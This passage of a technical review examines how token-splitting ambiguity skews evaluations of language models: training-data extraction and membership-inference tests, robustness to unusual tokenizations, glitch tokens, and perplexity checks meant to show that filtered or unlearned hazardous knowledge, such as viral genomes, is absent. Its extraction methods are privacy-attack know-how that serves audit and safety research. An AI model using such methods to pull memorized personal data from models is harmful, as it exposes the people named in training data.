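These studies usually use top-k sampling, which draws each token from only the k most probable ones, with k typically set to 40. All other tokens get a probability of zero, and the program rescales the probabilities of the k tokens to add up to 1.

Top-k sampling can rule out a non-canonical tokenization. Suppose the next word in a memorized passage is "cab", and the model gives the single token cab a probability of 0.95 and the token ca, ranked 60th, a probability of 0.0001. With k = 40, the model cannot write "cab" as ca+b. If the top 40 tokens have a total probability of 0.99, renormalizing raises the probability of cab from 0.95 to 0.96. When every alternative split has at least one token outside the top 40, the marginal and canonical probabilities are equal.

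Some alternatives will still survive. If the model is almost certain of the next token, the other 39 places go to tokens with tiny probabilities, which may include the start of another split of the same word.

Top-k sampling can also exclude the canonical tokenization. In the earlier example of "Hypnopaturist", almost all the probability was on Hyp+no+patu+rist, not on the canonical Hyp+nop+atu+rist. If nop ranked below 40th after Hyp, the canonical score under top-40 sampling would be zero, but the model could still write the word easily. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that the model can't produce the text.

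Tiwari and Suh give indirect evidence of how much top-k removes. They tested four-token names of people, places and organizations, and compared the probability of the exact name with the total probability of versions with one wrong token. Under ordinary sampling, these near misses were together more likely than the exact name for at least 36% of names in one dataset and 52% in another. Under top-k sampling, the figures fell to 11% and 9%, because top-k had set the probability of most near misses to zero. The near misses were mostly different names rather than other tokenizations of the same name, but top-k removes improbable tokens in both cases.

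Rescaling also raises the canonical probability. If the top 40 tokens have 98% of the probability at every step, rescaling multiplies the canonical probability of a 50-token suffix by (1 / 0.98)⁵⁰, or about 2.7. A 1-bit marginal gap is only a factor of two, so a canonical score under top-k sampling can be higher than the marginal probability under ordinary sampling. Comparing the two quantities requires using the same sampling method for both.

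### What a finding of no extraction leaves open

With the sampling method fixed, a suffix's canonical probability is never higher than its marginal probability over all tokenizations. A test that uses the canonical probability can therefore miss suffixes that the marginal would count as extracted, but it never counts one that the marginal would exclude at the same threshold. For example, a suffix with a canonical probability of 0.0006 has a marginal probability of at least 0.001, the threshold for extraction, if the canonical tokenization accounts for no more than 60% of the marginal.

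Summing over all tokenizations of a passage can raise a high probability by a smaller factor than a low one, because the total cannot exceed 1. The *Gatsby* passage has a canonical probability of 0.1431, so its marginal probability is at most seven times as large. For a passage at the threshold of 0.001, the marginal could be up to a thousand times as large, though a gap anywhere near that size would be exceptional in English prose.

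The Enron results allow a rough estimate of how many verdicts might change. Hayes and colleagues report how many attempts it takes to reach a given extraction rate, which lets us calculate the underlying probabilities. For Pythia 2.8B, about 1.3% of passages had an extraction probability of at least 4%, and 4.4% had a probability of at least 4.6 in a million. These thresholds are 13 bits apart, so lowering the threshold by one bit adds about 0.24 percentage points if the increase is even.

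On that assumption, about 2.6% of passages would pass a threshold of 0.001. Switching to the marginal would raise the rate to about 2.8% if every passage had a marginal gap of 1 bit, and to about 4% if the gap were 6 bits, as measured for GPT-2 on 200 characters of tweets. The overall rate for ordinary English would hardly change, but an evaluator could still be wrong about a particular email address or unusual name.

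Tests that require a continuous match can also understate memorization. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained models repeatedly on random sequences of letters, with each letter as one token. The models learned the tokens in no particular order, so a model could memorize most of a sequence and still fail a test that required an unbroken run. Summing over tokenizations would not help, because the model has not yet learned some of the letters.

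### Telling memorized text from predictable text

A model can also reproduce a training passage because the passage is easy to predict. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues measure this effect with matched controls, similar passages that the model can't have memorized. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before OLMo 2 32B's training cutoff and 5,000 from entries dated after it.

With 10-token suffixes, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate from the controls was 1.84%, so predictability could account for about 24% of the apparent extractions. With 50-token suffixes, the extraction rate was 0.74% and the false-positive rate was 0.04%. The only false positive was a control passage that turned out to contain text from the training data.

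For probabilistic extraction, the controls can also set the threshold. The researcher chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and ranks the controls by score. With 5,000 controls, the threshold is the fifth-highest score, and a training passage counts as memorized only if it scores higher. If the controls are a fair match, a new passage from outside the training data has at most a 0.1% chance of passing.

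This threshold was 0.95 for 10-token suffixes and 0.0000089 for 50-token suffixes. The second value is less than a hundredth of the usual 0.001. After subtracting the false-positive rate, 1.06% of the training passages counted as memorized with 10-token suffixes and 2.64% with 50-token suffixes.

Tests on whole books produced far lower thresholds. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues scored overlapping 50-token suffixes throughout four books from Llama 3.1's training data. They paired each with a book by the same author that came out after the training data ended. They removed quotations from older works, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" in one of the newer books, and then set each threshold at the highest score in the newer book. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹.

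By this standard, the memorized share was 68.5% for *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but the model had memorized almost nothing of the thriller *Killer Instinct*. Most of that text would never appear in practice. A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. With 100,000 attempts per suffix, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would appear exactly and 18.7% nearly exactly.

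Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore call a passage extractably memorized only if it passes two tests. Its score must exceed the threshold set by the controls, and the model must be almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. The first test checks for evidence that the model was trained on the passage. It can reasonably use the canonical score, since training used canonical tokens and the researcher scores the controls in the same way. The second test predicts what the model will write, so it should use the marginal.

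Tokenization also affects which texts count as controls. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) treats a text as absent from the training data if the two share no run of n tokens. In one experiment, tokens in the training copies were replaced with random ones often enough to break up every such run. A copy with the same letters but different tokens could also count as absent under this definition. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object that a model has effectively seen a text if its training data included a near-duplicate, however the tokenizer split it.

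### Would summing raise the controls more?

With a fixed threshold, switching to the marginal can only add extractions. When the controls set the threshold, switching can also remove extractions, because the marginal raises the controls' scores too. Suppose the best control has a canonical probability of 10⁻²¹ and a gap of 2 bits, so the switch raises the threshold from 10⁻²¹ to 4 × 10⁻²¹. A training passage with a canonical probability of 2 × 10⁻²¹ and a gap of half a bit rises only to 2.8 × 10⁻²¹, so it passed before the switch but fails after it.

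There is reason to expect larger gaps for the controls, though this is inferred, not measured. The less probable a text is, the larger its gap can be, and a control with a probability of 10⁻²¹ could in theory have a gap of 70 bits. Memorization also seems to be tied to particular tokens. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) tested whether models memorize some rare token sequences because the same text is common in the training data under other tokenizations. It found that rare sequences whose text was common in this way were, if anything, less likely to be memorized. If memorization doesn't carry over between tokenizations, the non-canonical versions of a memorized passage should add little to its probability.

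Passages full of names and other rare words could be exceptions, since a weakly memorized one may have a larger gap than a control in plain prose. Researchers would have to estimate the marginal for both groups to find out.

Summing would probably change the book results only slightly. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues raised the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* by a factor of 100,000 (16.6 bits), the memorized share fell from 68.5% to 55.6%, an average of 0.8 percentage points per bit. At that rate, if summing raised the threshold by 2 bits more than it raised the book's own scores, the share would fall by about 1.6 points. For 10-token suffixes, the threshold is 0.95 and could rise only to 1, a change of 0.07 bits.

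### Fifty tokens are not a fixed amount of text

Two evaluators who both use 50-token suffixes may be testing different amounts of text. A tokenizer that averages four characters per token gives a 200-character suffix, while one that averages five gives 250. If two models with these tokenizers both encode a memorized passage at 0.045 bits per character, the first assigns its suffix a probability of about 1 in 500 and the second about 1 in 2,400.

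| Characters per token | Characters in the suffix | Total bits | Extraction probability | Reaches 0.001? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 9.0 | 0.0020 | Yes |
| 5 | 250 | 11.25 | 0.0004 | No |

Both models assign the passage the same likelihood per character, but only the first counts as having memorized it. Summing over tokenizations would not remove this difference, because the two suffixes are different strings.

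The problem is likely to be worse across languages. If a tokenizer averages two characters per token in some language, a 50-token suffix has only 100 characters and may be easier to reproduce by chance, as the 10-token suffixes were in English. Controls in the same language would account for this, but a threshold of 0.001 taken from English tests would not.

The simplest remedy is to fix the length of the suffix in characters or bytes. The book study partly does this by reporting the share of a book's characters that its extracted suffixes cover, but each suffix is still 50 tokens long. The tokenizer may also affect how much a model memorizes in the first place. *How BPE Affects Memorization in Transformers* (2021) predicted that it would play a crucial role, since larger tokens give the model more distinct items to handle but shorter sequences to learn.

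### Tests of whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a text was in the training data, without requiring the model to reproduce it. The simplest test treats a low average loss per token as a sign that the model was trained on the text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) found that this test flags many texts that are merely repetitive, such as one sentence repeated over and over. Later tests therefore compare the loss with a baseline for how predictable the text is.

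These tests normally score the canonical tokenization of a text, which is reasonable when looking for evidence that the model was trained on that text. But tokenization still affects some of the comparisons.

*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) describes a test that compares the perplexity of a text with that of its lowercase version. Lowercasing a text often changes the number of tokens. Suppose the original has a negative log-likelihood of 20 bits over 10 tokens, and the lowercase version has 24 bits over 12 tokens. Both average 2 bits per token, so both have a perplexity of 4 and the test shows no difference, even though the model assigns the original 16 times the probability. Comparing total bits or bits per character would avoid this problem.

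Another test divides the model's loss by the loss of a reference model. An awkward canonical split may raise both losses if the models share a tokenizer, so that its effect partly cancels out, but it may raise only one if their tokenizers differ. A third test compares the loss with the text's size after ordinary file compression, which doesn't depend on the model's tokenizer.

Min-K%, a baseline in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025), averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens in the text. These are likely to include tokens from the canonical splits of rare words. For example, the token "nop" in "Hypnopaturist" could get a very low score because the model assigns a higher probability to another split of the same letters, even if the word itself is quite probable under the model.

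*(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) runs a separate membership test on each token, comparing it with every other token in the vocabulary. Some of those alternatives can begin the same text as the true token. If the next word in the training data is "cab", for example, the test treats the token "ca" as an alternative to "cab", even though the model may follow "ca" with "b" and produce the same word.

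## How models read text that is split in unusual ways

So far, the sums over tokenizations have covered text that a model writes or an evaluator scores. A prompt can also be split in many ways, but changing the split tests whether the model can read the new tokens. A model may understand a question split into single letters and still almost never split its own text that way.

In principle, a string-level score covers the prompt too. If the prompt ends at a token boundary,

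P(answer | prompt text) = sum over tokenizations T of the prompt of share(T) × P(answer | T)

where share(T) is the part of the prompt's marginal probability that comes from T. In the six-token model, the canonical tokenization of "cab" has a share of 91%. Suppose the model answers a question about "cab" correctly 90% of the time after the canonical token and 50% of the time after any other split. The string-level figure is 0.91 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.5, or about 86%. With a canonical share of 99.9%, it would be 89.96%, practically the same as the canonical figure. Rare words and odd formatting can lower the canonical share, but the tokenizations that gain probability usually differ from the canonical one in only a few places.

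The experiments below measure how well models read prompts that are split in unusual ways. This formula gives those splits almost no weight, so including them in a string-level score would barely change the score.

### Random splits and single characters

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks using prompts with unusual tokenizations. In one condition, they drew a random tokenization from all those that cut the canonical tokens into smaller pieces. In the other, they split the prompt into single characters. The table shows the average share of its normal performance that each model kept and its accuracy on MMLU, both in percent.

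| Model | Kept, random | Kept, characters | MMLU, canonical | MMLU, random | MMLU, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 93.4 | 90.8 | 71.7 | 68.0 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 87.7 | 79.4 | 68.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 73.1 | 62.0 | 59.5 | 43.2 | 30.4 |

These models were trained almost entirely on canonical text, so Qwen's result is remarkable. However, the percentages of accuracy kept overstate how well the models read such text, because guessing gets 25% on MMLU. When text was split into single characters, OLMo kept about half of its MMLU accuracy but only 16% of its margin over guessing. Llama kept 44% of that margin and Qwen 84%.

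Performance generally fell as the splits became finer, but unusual splits helped on a few tasks. Llama's tokenizer cuts numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849+207+991+3. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right instead, as in 8+492+079+913, accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting prompts into characters raised accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5% on counting letters and from 68.6% to 82.9% on choosing the right description of a piece of code. A model's performance on canonical prompts can therefore be well below what it can do with the same text split differently.

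### Reading without being able to continue

Base models behave very differently. When Zheng and colleagues gave them instructions split into characters, at most 32% of the words in their replies were among the 10,000 most common English words. Asked for a recipe for guests, one base model began "I aam glade tio hear" and continued in the same way, though it mentioned guests and a home.

The ability to reply fluently appeared with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on example instructions and responses. To find out why, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama base model with different formats. With the usual chat format, 79% of the words in its replies were common English words, compared with 7% when the instruction and response were joined without markers. A plain "Question" and "Answer" format also worked, so the model seems to need a clear sign that its reply is separate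 from the prompt.

Two further tests suggest that base models can read the split words. In the first, the models had to repeat a word and correct any typos. With words split into unusual tokens, the Llama 3.1 8B base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the chat version 92.0%. In the second, the models saw a misspelled word alongside a correctly spelled word split into unusual tokens, and had to pick the misspelled one. The base model scored 48.2% and the chat model 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both models recognize the word but treat the unusual tokens as spelling mistakes. The base model then continues in the same misspelled style, while the chat model has learned to answer in good English however the prompt is written.

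Splitting a question into characters can distort the results of tests that score answers by likelihood. A base model may interpret the question correctly but still give the correct answer a low probability because it favors a misspelled one.

### How the ability develops

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, measured more directly how well a model reads unusually split text. They gave OLMo 2 7B each of 50 Wikipedia passages twice in a row and told it that the two texts were identical. The first copy had randomly split tokens, and the second was canonical. They scored only the second copy, and the first can improve that score only if the model can read it.

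Without a first copy, the average loss was about 2.5 per token, or a typical token probability of 8%. After a randomly split first copy, the loss fell to about 0.06, or a probability of 94%, close to the result with a canonical first copy. The benefit grew during pretraining, before the model had seen any example conversations, which agrees with the finding that base models can read split words. However, copying a passage requires recovering its spelling, which is easier than answering questions about it.

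Jain and colleagues also compared the model's internal state at the end of a programming prompt with its state at the end of the same prompt tokenized in other ways. Over pretraining, the states moved closer together in every plotted layer except the last, where the average difference grew. The tokenizations never became fully equivalent for the model, so the researchers call the symmetry partial.

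The remaining differences can change the model's answer. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Jain and colleagues gave the chat version of OLMo 2 7B up to 151 tokenizations of each prompt and always took the most probable next token. Some tokenizations led to correct programs for problems that random sampling from the prompt's canonical tokenization never solved. Overall, though, random sampling solved more problems than varying the tokenization did, and so did adding typos to the prompt.

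Such successes can be rare. For each of five problems, Jain and colleagues tried 256 tokenizations, and between 1 and 13 of them led to a correct program. They then joined the tokens of each successful tokenization step by step, keeping a change only if the program still passed. This produced 459 more successful tokenizations for three of the problems but none for the other two, so the successes on those two may have depended on a lucky combination of tokens.

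An evaluator who counts a problem as solved if any tokenization works must account for the number of attempts. On a four-option multiple-choice test, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. A fair comparison gives the canonical prompt the same number of attempts.

### Differences between languages

Models tend to handle unusual splits better in English than in other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested three chat models in 27 languages on six sets of questions. They drew random tokenizations from all possible ones, not only those finer than the canonical one. The table shows the average relative loss of accuracy.

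| Model | Random | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Larger models did somewhat better. When models had to find answers in a text, random splitting reduced Qwen3's accuracy by 14.6% at 4 billion parameters and by 10.8% at 14 billion. The type of question had no consistent effect across studies. Ghosh and Jyothi found that accuracy usually fell more on short-answer questions than on multiple-choice ones, whereas Zheng and colleagues found the opposite in English.

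Random tokenizations are usually longer than canonical ones, and the extra length might be what lowers accuracy. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore repeated their school science test with tokenizations at most 5% longer than the canonical one. Accuracy barely changed in English (88.0% to 87.9%) or Chinese (86.9% to 86.7%), but it fell from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic and from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian. They conclude that the position of the token boundaries matters, not only the length. But the average loss over the 24 languages they report was only 2.8 points, while with unrestricted random splits even the least affected model, Qwen3, lost 6.5 points on this test. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from longer sequences or from changing more tokens at once.

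Models are more likely to get a randomly split question wrong if its canonical version already has more tokens per word. In English, after allowing for whether the model got the canonical version right, the odds of a correct answer fell to about a third with each additional token per word. The relationship was much weaker in Basque and Italian. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that models also generally do better on canonical input when the tokenizer leaves every word whole. That comparison is harder to interpret, because the words that get split, such as "ostriches", are also rarer.

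Some tokenizers allow few alternative tokenizations in certain languages. Qwen3's tokenizer splits Gujarati almost into single characters, and Ghosh and Jyothi count only about 13 tokenizations for a typical sentence, compared with about 10⁶⁰ under Gemma's tokenizer. For many Armenian sentences, they count only one under Qwen3's. Small losses from random splitting in these languages don't show that the model can read unusual splits, because random splitting hardly changes the input.

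Ghosh and Jyothi also trained Qwen3 on English questions with up to 30 tokenizations each. With the best mixture, average accuracy across languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical prompts and from 71.8% to 74.8% on randomly split ones. The relative loss from random splitting was 8.5% before training and 8.6% after it, so the training improved the model's accuracy but did not make it less sensitive to tokenization, although they describe it as an effective remedy for that sensitivity.

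### Tokens that the model has hardly seen

In all these cases, the model was trained on the canonical tokenization. But some vocabularies contain under-trained tokens, or "glitch tokens", which rarely or never appeared in the model's training data. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) gives the well-known example "solidgoldmagikarp". Developers often build the vocabulary from a different and smaller collection of text than the one they use to train the model, so a string can be common in the text used to build the vocabulary and nearly absent from the training data.

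*From Where Words Come* (2026) examined three models for writing code. In StarCoder2, 44% of the under-trained tokens came from variable names, probably because a few large software projects repeated those names many times. In CodeGemma and Qwen2.5 Coder, most under-trained tokens were words or characters from non-Latin scripts.

A model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training. If a token never appears in the training data, its embedding carries almost no information about the letters it stands for. *MUTANT* (2025) uses this to find suspicious tokens. It adds dummy tokens that never occur in the training data, averages their embeddings, and looks for real tokens with embeddings close to that average. *How Many Glitch Tokens Hide in Popular LLMs?* describes a further check that prompts the model in several ways to output a suspicious token and records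 the highest probability the token receives.

A string can be much more probable than the single token that encodes it. Suppose a rare chemical name is a single under-trained token, and training has lowered its probability to one in a trillion. The model may still write the name in familiar pieces with a probability of one in ten thousand. The marginal gap would then be about 27 bits, far larger than any measured on ordinary text, and judged by its canonical score alone, the model would seem unable to produce the name.

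Similarly, a model reading a question that contains that name receives the name as a token it can't interpret, but it might answer correctly if the name were split into several tokens. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes repairing glitch tokens in trained models by retokenizing them locally.

Whether the model "knows" about the chemical then depends on what is being claimed. The deployed system gives a wrong answer when a user types the name, but the model does contain some information about the chemical. The failure may also be very narrow, since a capital letter, a hyphen or a missing space can change how the tokenizer splits the name. An evaluator who wants to show that a model lacks some knowledge, including knowledge a developer has tried to remove, should therefore test more than one spelling or split.

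The evidence that a model knows something is strongest when the evaluator chooses the alternative split in advance and that split works on many questions, as with the grouping of digits. One correct answer among hundreds of random splits is weak evidence.

### Text stored and tokenized again

Evaluators often save a model's output as text and score it later. The tokenizer then splits the text into its canonical tokens. If the model generated different tokens, the score is for a sequence that it didn't produce.

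Suppose the six-token model writes "cab" as ca+b, which has a probability of 0.02. The log contains only the string "cab", and re-encoding it gives a score of 0.60, which is 30 times as high. The error can also go the other way, as with "Hypnopaturist", where the re-encoded text would score far below the probability of the tokens that Gemma nearly always writes. Re-encoding also changes the context for everything after the word, including later occurrences that the model split in the same unusual way.

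The marginal probability avoids this error because it doesn't depend on which tokens the model used in that run. But studying the model's confidence at each step of the run requires the original tokens. Reinforcement learning requires them too, because retokenization drift makes the trainer learn from what *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of training software, calls "a trajectory that never occurred".

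*How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* measured how often re-encoding changes the tokens in a model's output, using four models and 2,048 outputs for each model and task. The table shows the percentage of outputs whose tokens changed.

| Model | Addition | School math | School math, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.20 | 4.05 | 5.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
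| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Affected outputs differed in only 2.6 tokens on average, and at most 0.08% of all tokens changed in any setting. In about three quarters of the places that changed, the tokenizer joined tokens that the model had written separately. In most of the others, it moved the boundary between tokens, for example from H+AVING to HAV+ING.

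Other measurements are higher. Informal tests in 2026 found that between 0% and 5% of tokens were non-canonical, depending on the context. Rates were near zero for English prompts and lower in larger models. On translated school math problems, Chatzi and colleagues found non-canonical tokens in 4.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's English answers, 22.3% of its German ones and 32.7% of its Swahili ones. Even the English figure is many times the 0.24% in the table for a similar task. Differences in prompts, answer length or sampling settings could explain the gap.

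The model also reads its own unusual tokens as it continues writing, but this seems to do little harm. Chatzi and colleagues compared ordinary sampling with their blocking method on German math answers that had become non-canonical. Llama's accuracy was 37% with both methods, and Qwen's was 63% with ordinary sampling and 62% with blocking, with margins of error of 5 or 6 points.

The effect on training is less clear. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, splitting about one token in 25 changed a single training step roughly half as much as using a different batch of examples did. That splitting rate is about 50 times the highest rate of changed tokens in the audit. In 14 of 18 pairs of full training runs, the run with the original tokens finished ahead of the one with a tenth of its tokens split. Its average lead across all pairs was 1.6 percentage points, with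 a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8.

Saving the token IDs along with the text avoids the problem. This is especially useful for conversations and tool calls, where rebuilding the record can change the text itself. In small tests in the same study, reapplying a chat template changed the text in four of six cases, and rewriting a tool call from its stored form changed it in all nine. Summing over the tokenizations of the rebuilt text can't correct for this, because the model wrote a different string.

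## Perplexity as evidence that dangerous knowledge is absent

Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing texts on the subject from its training data. Others try to take the knowledge out of a finished model, which is the aim of unlearning. Both groups then need to check whether they succeeded. One cheap check is to measure the model's perplexity on texts about the subject and treat a high value as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge. The argument has three steps:

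1. The model gives these texts a low likelihood.
2. It therefore can't predict what is in them.
3. It therefore lacks the knowledge they contain.

The choice between the canonical and the marginal probability affects only the first step. The other two steps would be open to doubt even if evaluators could compute every marginal probability exactly.

### The direction and size of the error

The canonical score can understate a text's probability but not overstate it, so it can make a single model appear less knowledgeable than it is, but not more. This is a problem for claims that knowledge is absent, because part of a high perplexity may come from the tokenizer. It doesn't undermine claims that a model knows a subject, because the marginal perplexity is never higher than the canonical perplexity.

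Cao and Rimell found that canonical perplexity was 1.9% higher than their marginal estimate on the scientific abstracts they tested. Texts on dangerous subjects are also technical, and rare names account for most of the gap. The table compares how much different gaps would change the perplexity of a passage with 1,200 characters and 300 canonical tokens with the effect of an intervention that doubles it.

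| Source of the difference | Bits over the passage | Increase in perplexity per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's average gap on Wikipedia | 6 | 1.4% |
| Ten technical names with a gap of 1 bit each | 10 | 2.3% |
| GPT-2's average gap on tweets | 37 | 8.9% |
| Ten names with a gap of 11 bits each, like "Hypnopaturist" | 110 | 29% |
| An intervention that doubles perplexity | 300 | 100% |

An ordinary gap can't explain a doubling of perplexity, since even ten extreme names would account for only about a third of the added bits. But if an intervention raised perplexity by 5%, the whole increase could come from tokenization.

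The gap matters most when an evaluator scores only the names. Suppose a model's canonical probability for a compound's name is one in 16,000 (14 bits), and the gap is 11 bits. The model would then write the name about one time in eight.

### Comparing a model with its unfiltered twin

No particular perplexity value separates models that know a subject from models that don't, so researchers usually compare two models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on ordinary and on filtered data. Models of this size are too weak to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as a harmless substitute. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. In one version, the model received these tokens as input but was not trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder also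 replaced them in the input.

Rathi and Radford then measured the loss on medical articles, with biology papers and non-medical papers as controls. Without the controls, high loss on medical text could mean that filtering had made the model worse at predicting text in general.

To make the loss easier to interpret, they asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For their largest model, replacing the medical tokens was equivalent to cutting the training computation by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing whole documents.

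A small change in loss can change such a factor considerably. If loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, a 1% lower loss corresponds to 1.01²⁰, or about 1.22, times as much computation. If summing over tokenizations lowered the filtered model's loss by 1% more than the unfiltered model's, the factor of 7,000 would fall to about 5,700, but the conclusion that filtering greatly weakened the model's medical predictions would stand.

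Comparing two models with the same tokenizer on the same text cancels out any gap between token-level and string-level likelihood that they have in common, but not a change in that gap caused by the intervention. If a filter removes every occurrence of a word from the training data, the model is no longer trained on the word's canonical split, so it may favor that split less and the gap may grow. The table gives an invented example for the diabetes drug metformin, in which the canonical share is 95% in the unfiltered model and 40% in the filtered one.

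| Model | Canonical bits | Gap | Marginal bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 6.00 | 0.07 | 5.93 |
| Filtered | 16.00 | 1.32 | 14.68 |
| Increase | 10.00 | 1.25 | 8.75 |

Here an eighth of the apparent effect comes from tokenization, though this is predicted from how training works, not measured. Rathi and Radford removed unrelated tokens from the test articles, which gives technical terms more weight in the result. Their medical scores may therefore be more affected by the problem than an average over whole articles would be.

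Unlearning could change the gap far more, because some methods train the model against the canonical tokens of the unwanted text. Suppose such a method lowers the canonical probability of a name from 0.20 to one in a million but leaves the total probability of all other splits at 0.001. The canonical probability falls by a factor of 200,000, while the marginal probability falls by a factor of about 200.

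### Comparing models with different tokenizers

A developer who has no otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data may compare the filtered model with another developer's model. If the two models use different tokenizers, comparing their perplexity per token is misleading.

Taylor and McCoy measured this effect for 18 models on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Llama 3's tokenizer splits the text into 288,768 tokens and Mixtral's into 328,704, which is 13.8% more. To compare a model B with a reference model A, they spread B's total loss over A's token count:

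normalized perplexity of B = (perplexity of B)^(B's tokens / A's tokens)

Mixtral 8x7B has a perplexity of 4.104. Raising that to the power of 1.138, the ratio of the token counts, gives 4.99, an increase of 21.6%. The next table gives results for four of the models, with Llama 3's tokenizer as the reference. The last column is the token count multiplied by the log₂ of the perplexity.

| Model | Tokens | Perplexity | Normalized perplexity | Total bits |
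|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 328,704 | 4.104 | 4.989 | 670,000 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 294,912 | 4.740 | 4.899 | 662,000 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | 299,008 | 6.256 | 6.676 | 791,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 288,768 | 6.404 | 6.404 | 774,000 |

Mixtral looks clearly better than Gemma on raw perplexity but needs about 1% more bits for the same text. The ranking of Qwen and Llama also reverses after normalization. Bits per byte would give the same order as the normalized scores, because it divides each model's total bits by the same number of bytes.

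The ratio of token counts has to be measured on the text under test. Mixtral's tokenizer produces 13.8% more tokens than Llama's on Wikipedia articles, but the figure could be quite different for papers full of chemical or biological names.

Technical names can also distort comparisons between texts under a single tokenizer. Suppose a model needs 15 bits to encode an unfamiliar name. If the name is one token, its perplexity is 2¹⁵, or 32,768, but if it is split into five tokens, the average is 3 bits per token and the perplexity is 8. A passage full of long, finely split names can have a moderate perplexity per token even though the model predicts the names badly. This error is in the opposite direction from the marginal gap, and using bits per byte avoids it.

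Like bits per byte, normalized perplexity still includes the marginal gap. After normalization, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 4B differ by only 0.08% in total bits. On transcribed speech, the marginal gaps of GPT-2 and BLOOM, as a share of each model's score, differed by far more than that.

The vocabulary also affects probability in a way that converting units cannot correct. In the smallest model that Lesci and colleagues studied, having its own token made a string about 17 times as probable. If a developer built a new tokenizer from filtered data, dangerous terms might lose their tokens and become less probable for that reason alone. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using the same existing tokenizer for all its language models, some trained with documents related to biological threats and some without.

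### Genome models that read one letter at a time

In genome models, tokenization can't be the explanation. These models train on DNA, written with the letters A, C, G and T for its four nucleotides. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe an open model with up to 40 billion parameters. To reduce the risk of misuse, they left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They then reported high perplexity on such viruses as verification that the exclusion had worked. *Protein Set Transformer* lists the protein model ESM3-open as another whose developers filtered out viral sequences.

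Evo 2 tokenizes DNA as bytes, with one nucleotide per token. Its vocabulary also includes a few special symbols, for example to join separate stretches of DNA, but none of them represents a nucleotide. A sequence such as GATTACA therefore has only one tokenization, so the marginal gap is zero.

The ambiguity returns in genome models whose tokens can span several nucleotides. *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025) lists METAGENE-1, which uses byte-pair encoding, and GENERator, which uses tokens of six nucleotides. If all tokens have six nucleotides, a sequence whose length is a multiple of six has only one tokenization, but starting one nucleotide later changes every token. Perplexity also depends on token length. A model that guesses evenly has a perplexity of 4 with single-nucleotide tokens and 4⁶, or 4,096, with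 six-nucleotide tokens, though both equal 2 bits per nucleotide.

Even an exact perplexity doesn't show that a model has no knowledge at all. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) gives average perplexities for ProGen2, a model of protein sequences. Proteins are chains of 20 standard kinds of amino acids, so guessing uniformly among them gives a perplexity of 20.

| Sequences | Average perplexity under ProGen2 |
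|---|---|
| Proteins from cells | 7.2 |
| Proteins from human viruses | 14.0 |
| Shuffled proteins from cells | 18.3 |
| Shuffled viral proteins | 18.7 |
| Random sequences | 22.1 |

ProGen2 predicts viral proteins much worse than proteins from cells, but better than the same viral proteins with their amino acids in random order. Its perplexity is 14.0 on the viral proteins and 18.7 on the shuffled ones, a difference of about 0.42 bits per amino acid, or roughly 125 bits over a protein of 300 amino acids. A model can therefore have learned a good deal about unfamiliar sequences even when its perplexity on them is high compared with familiar ones.

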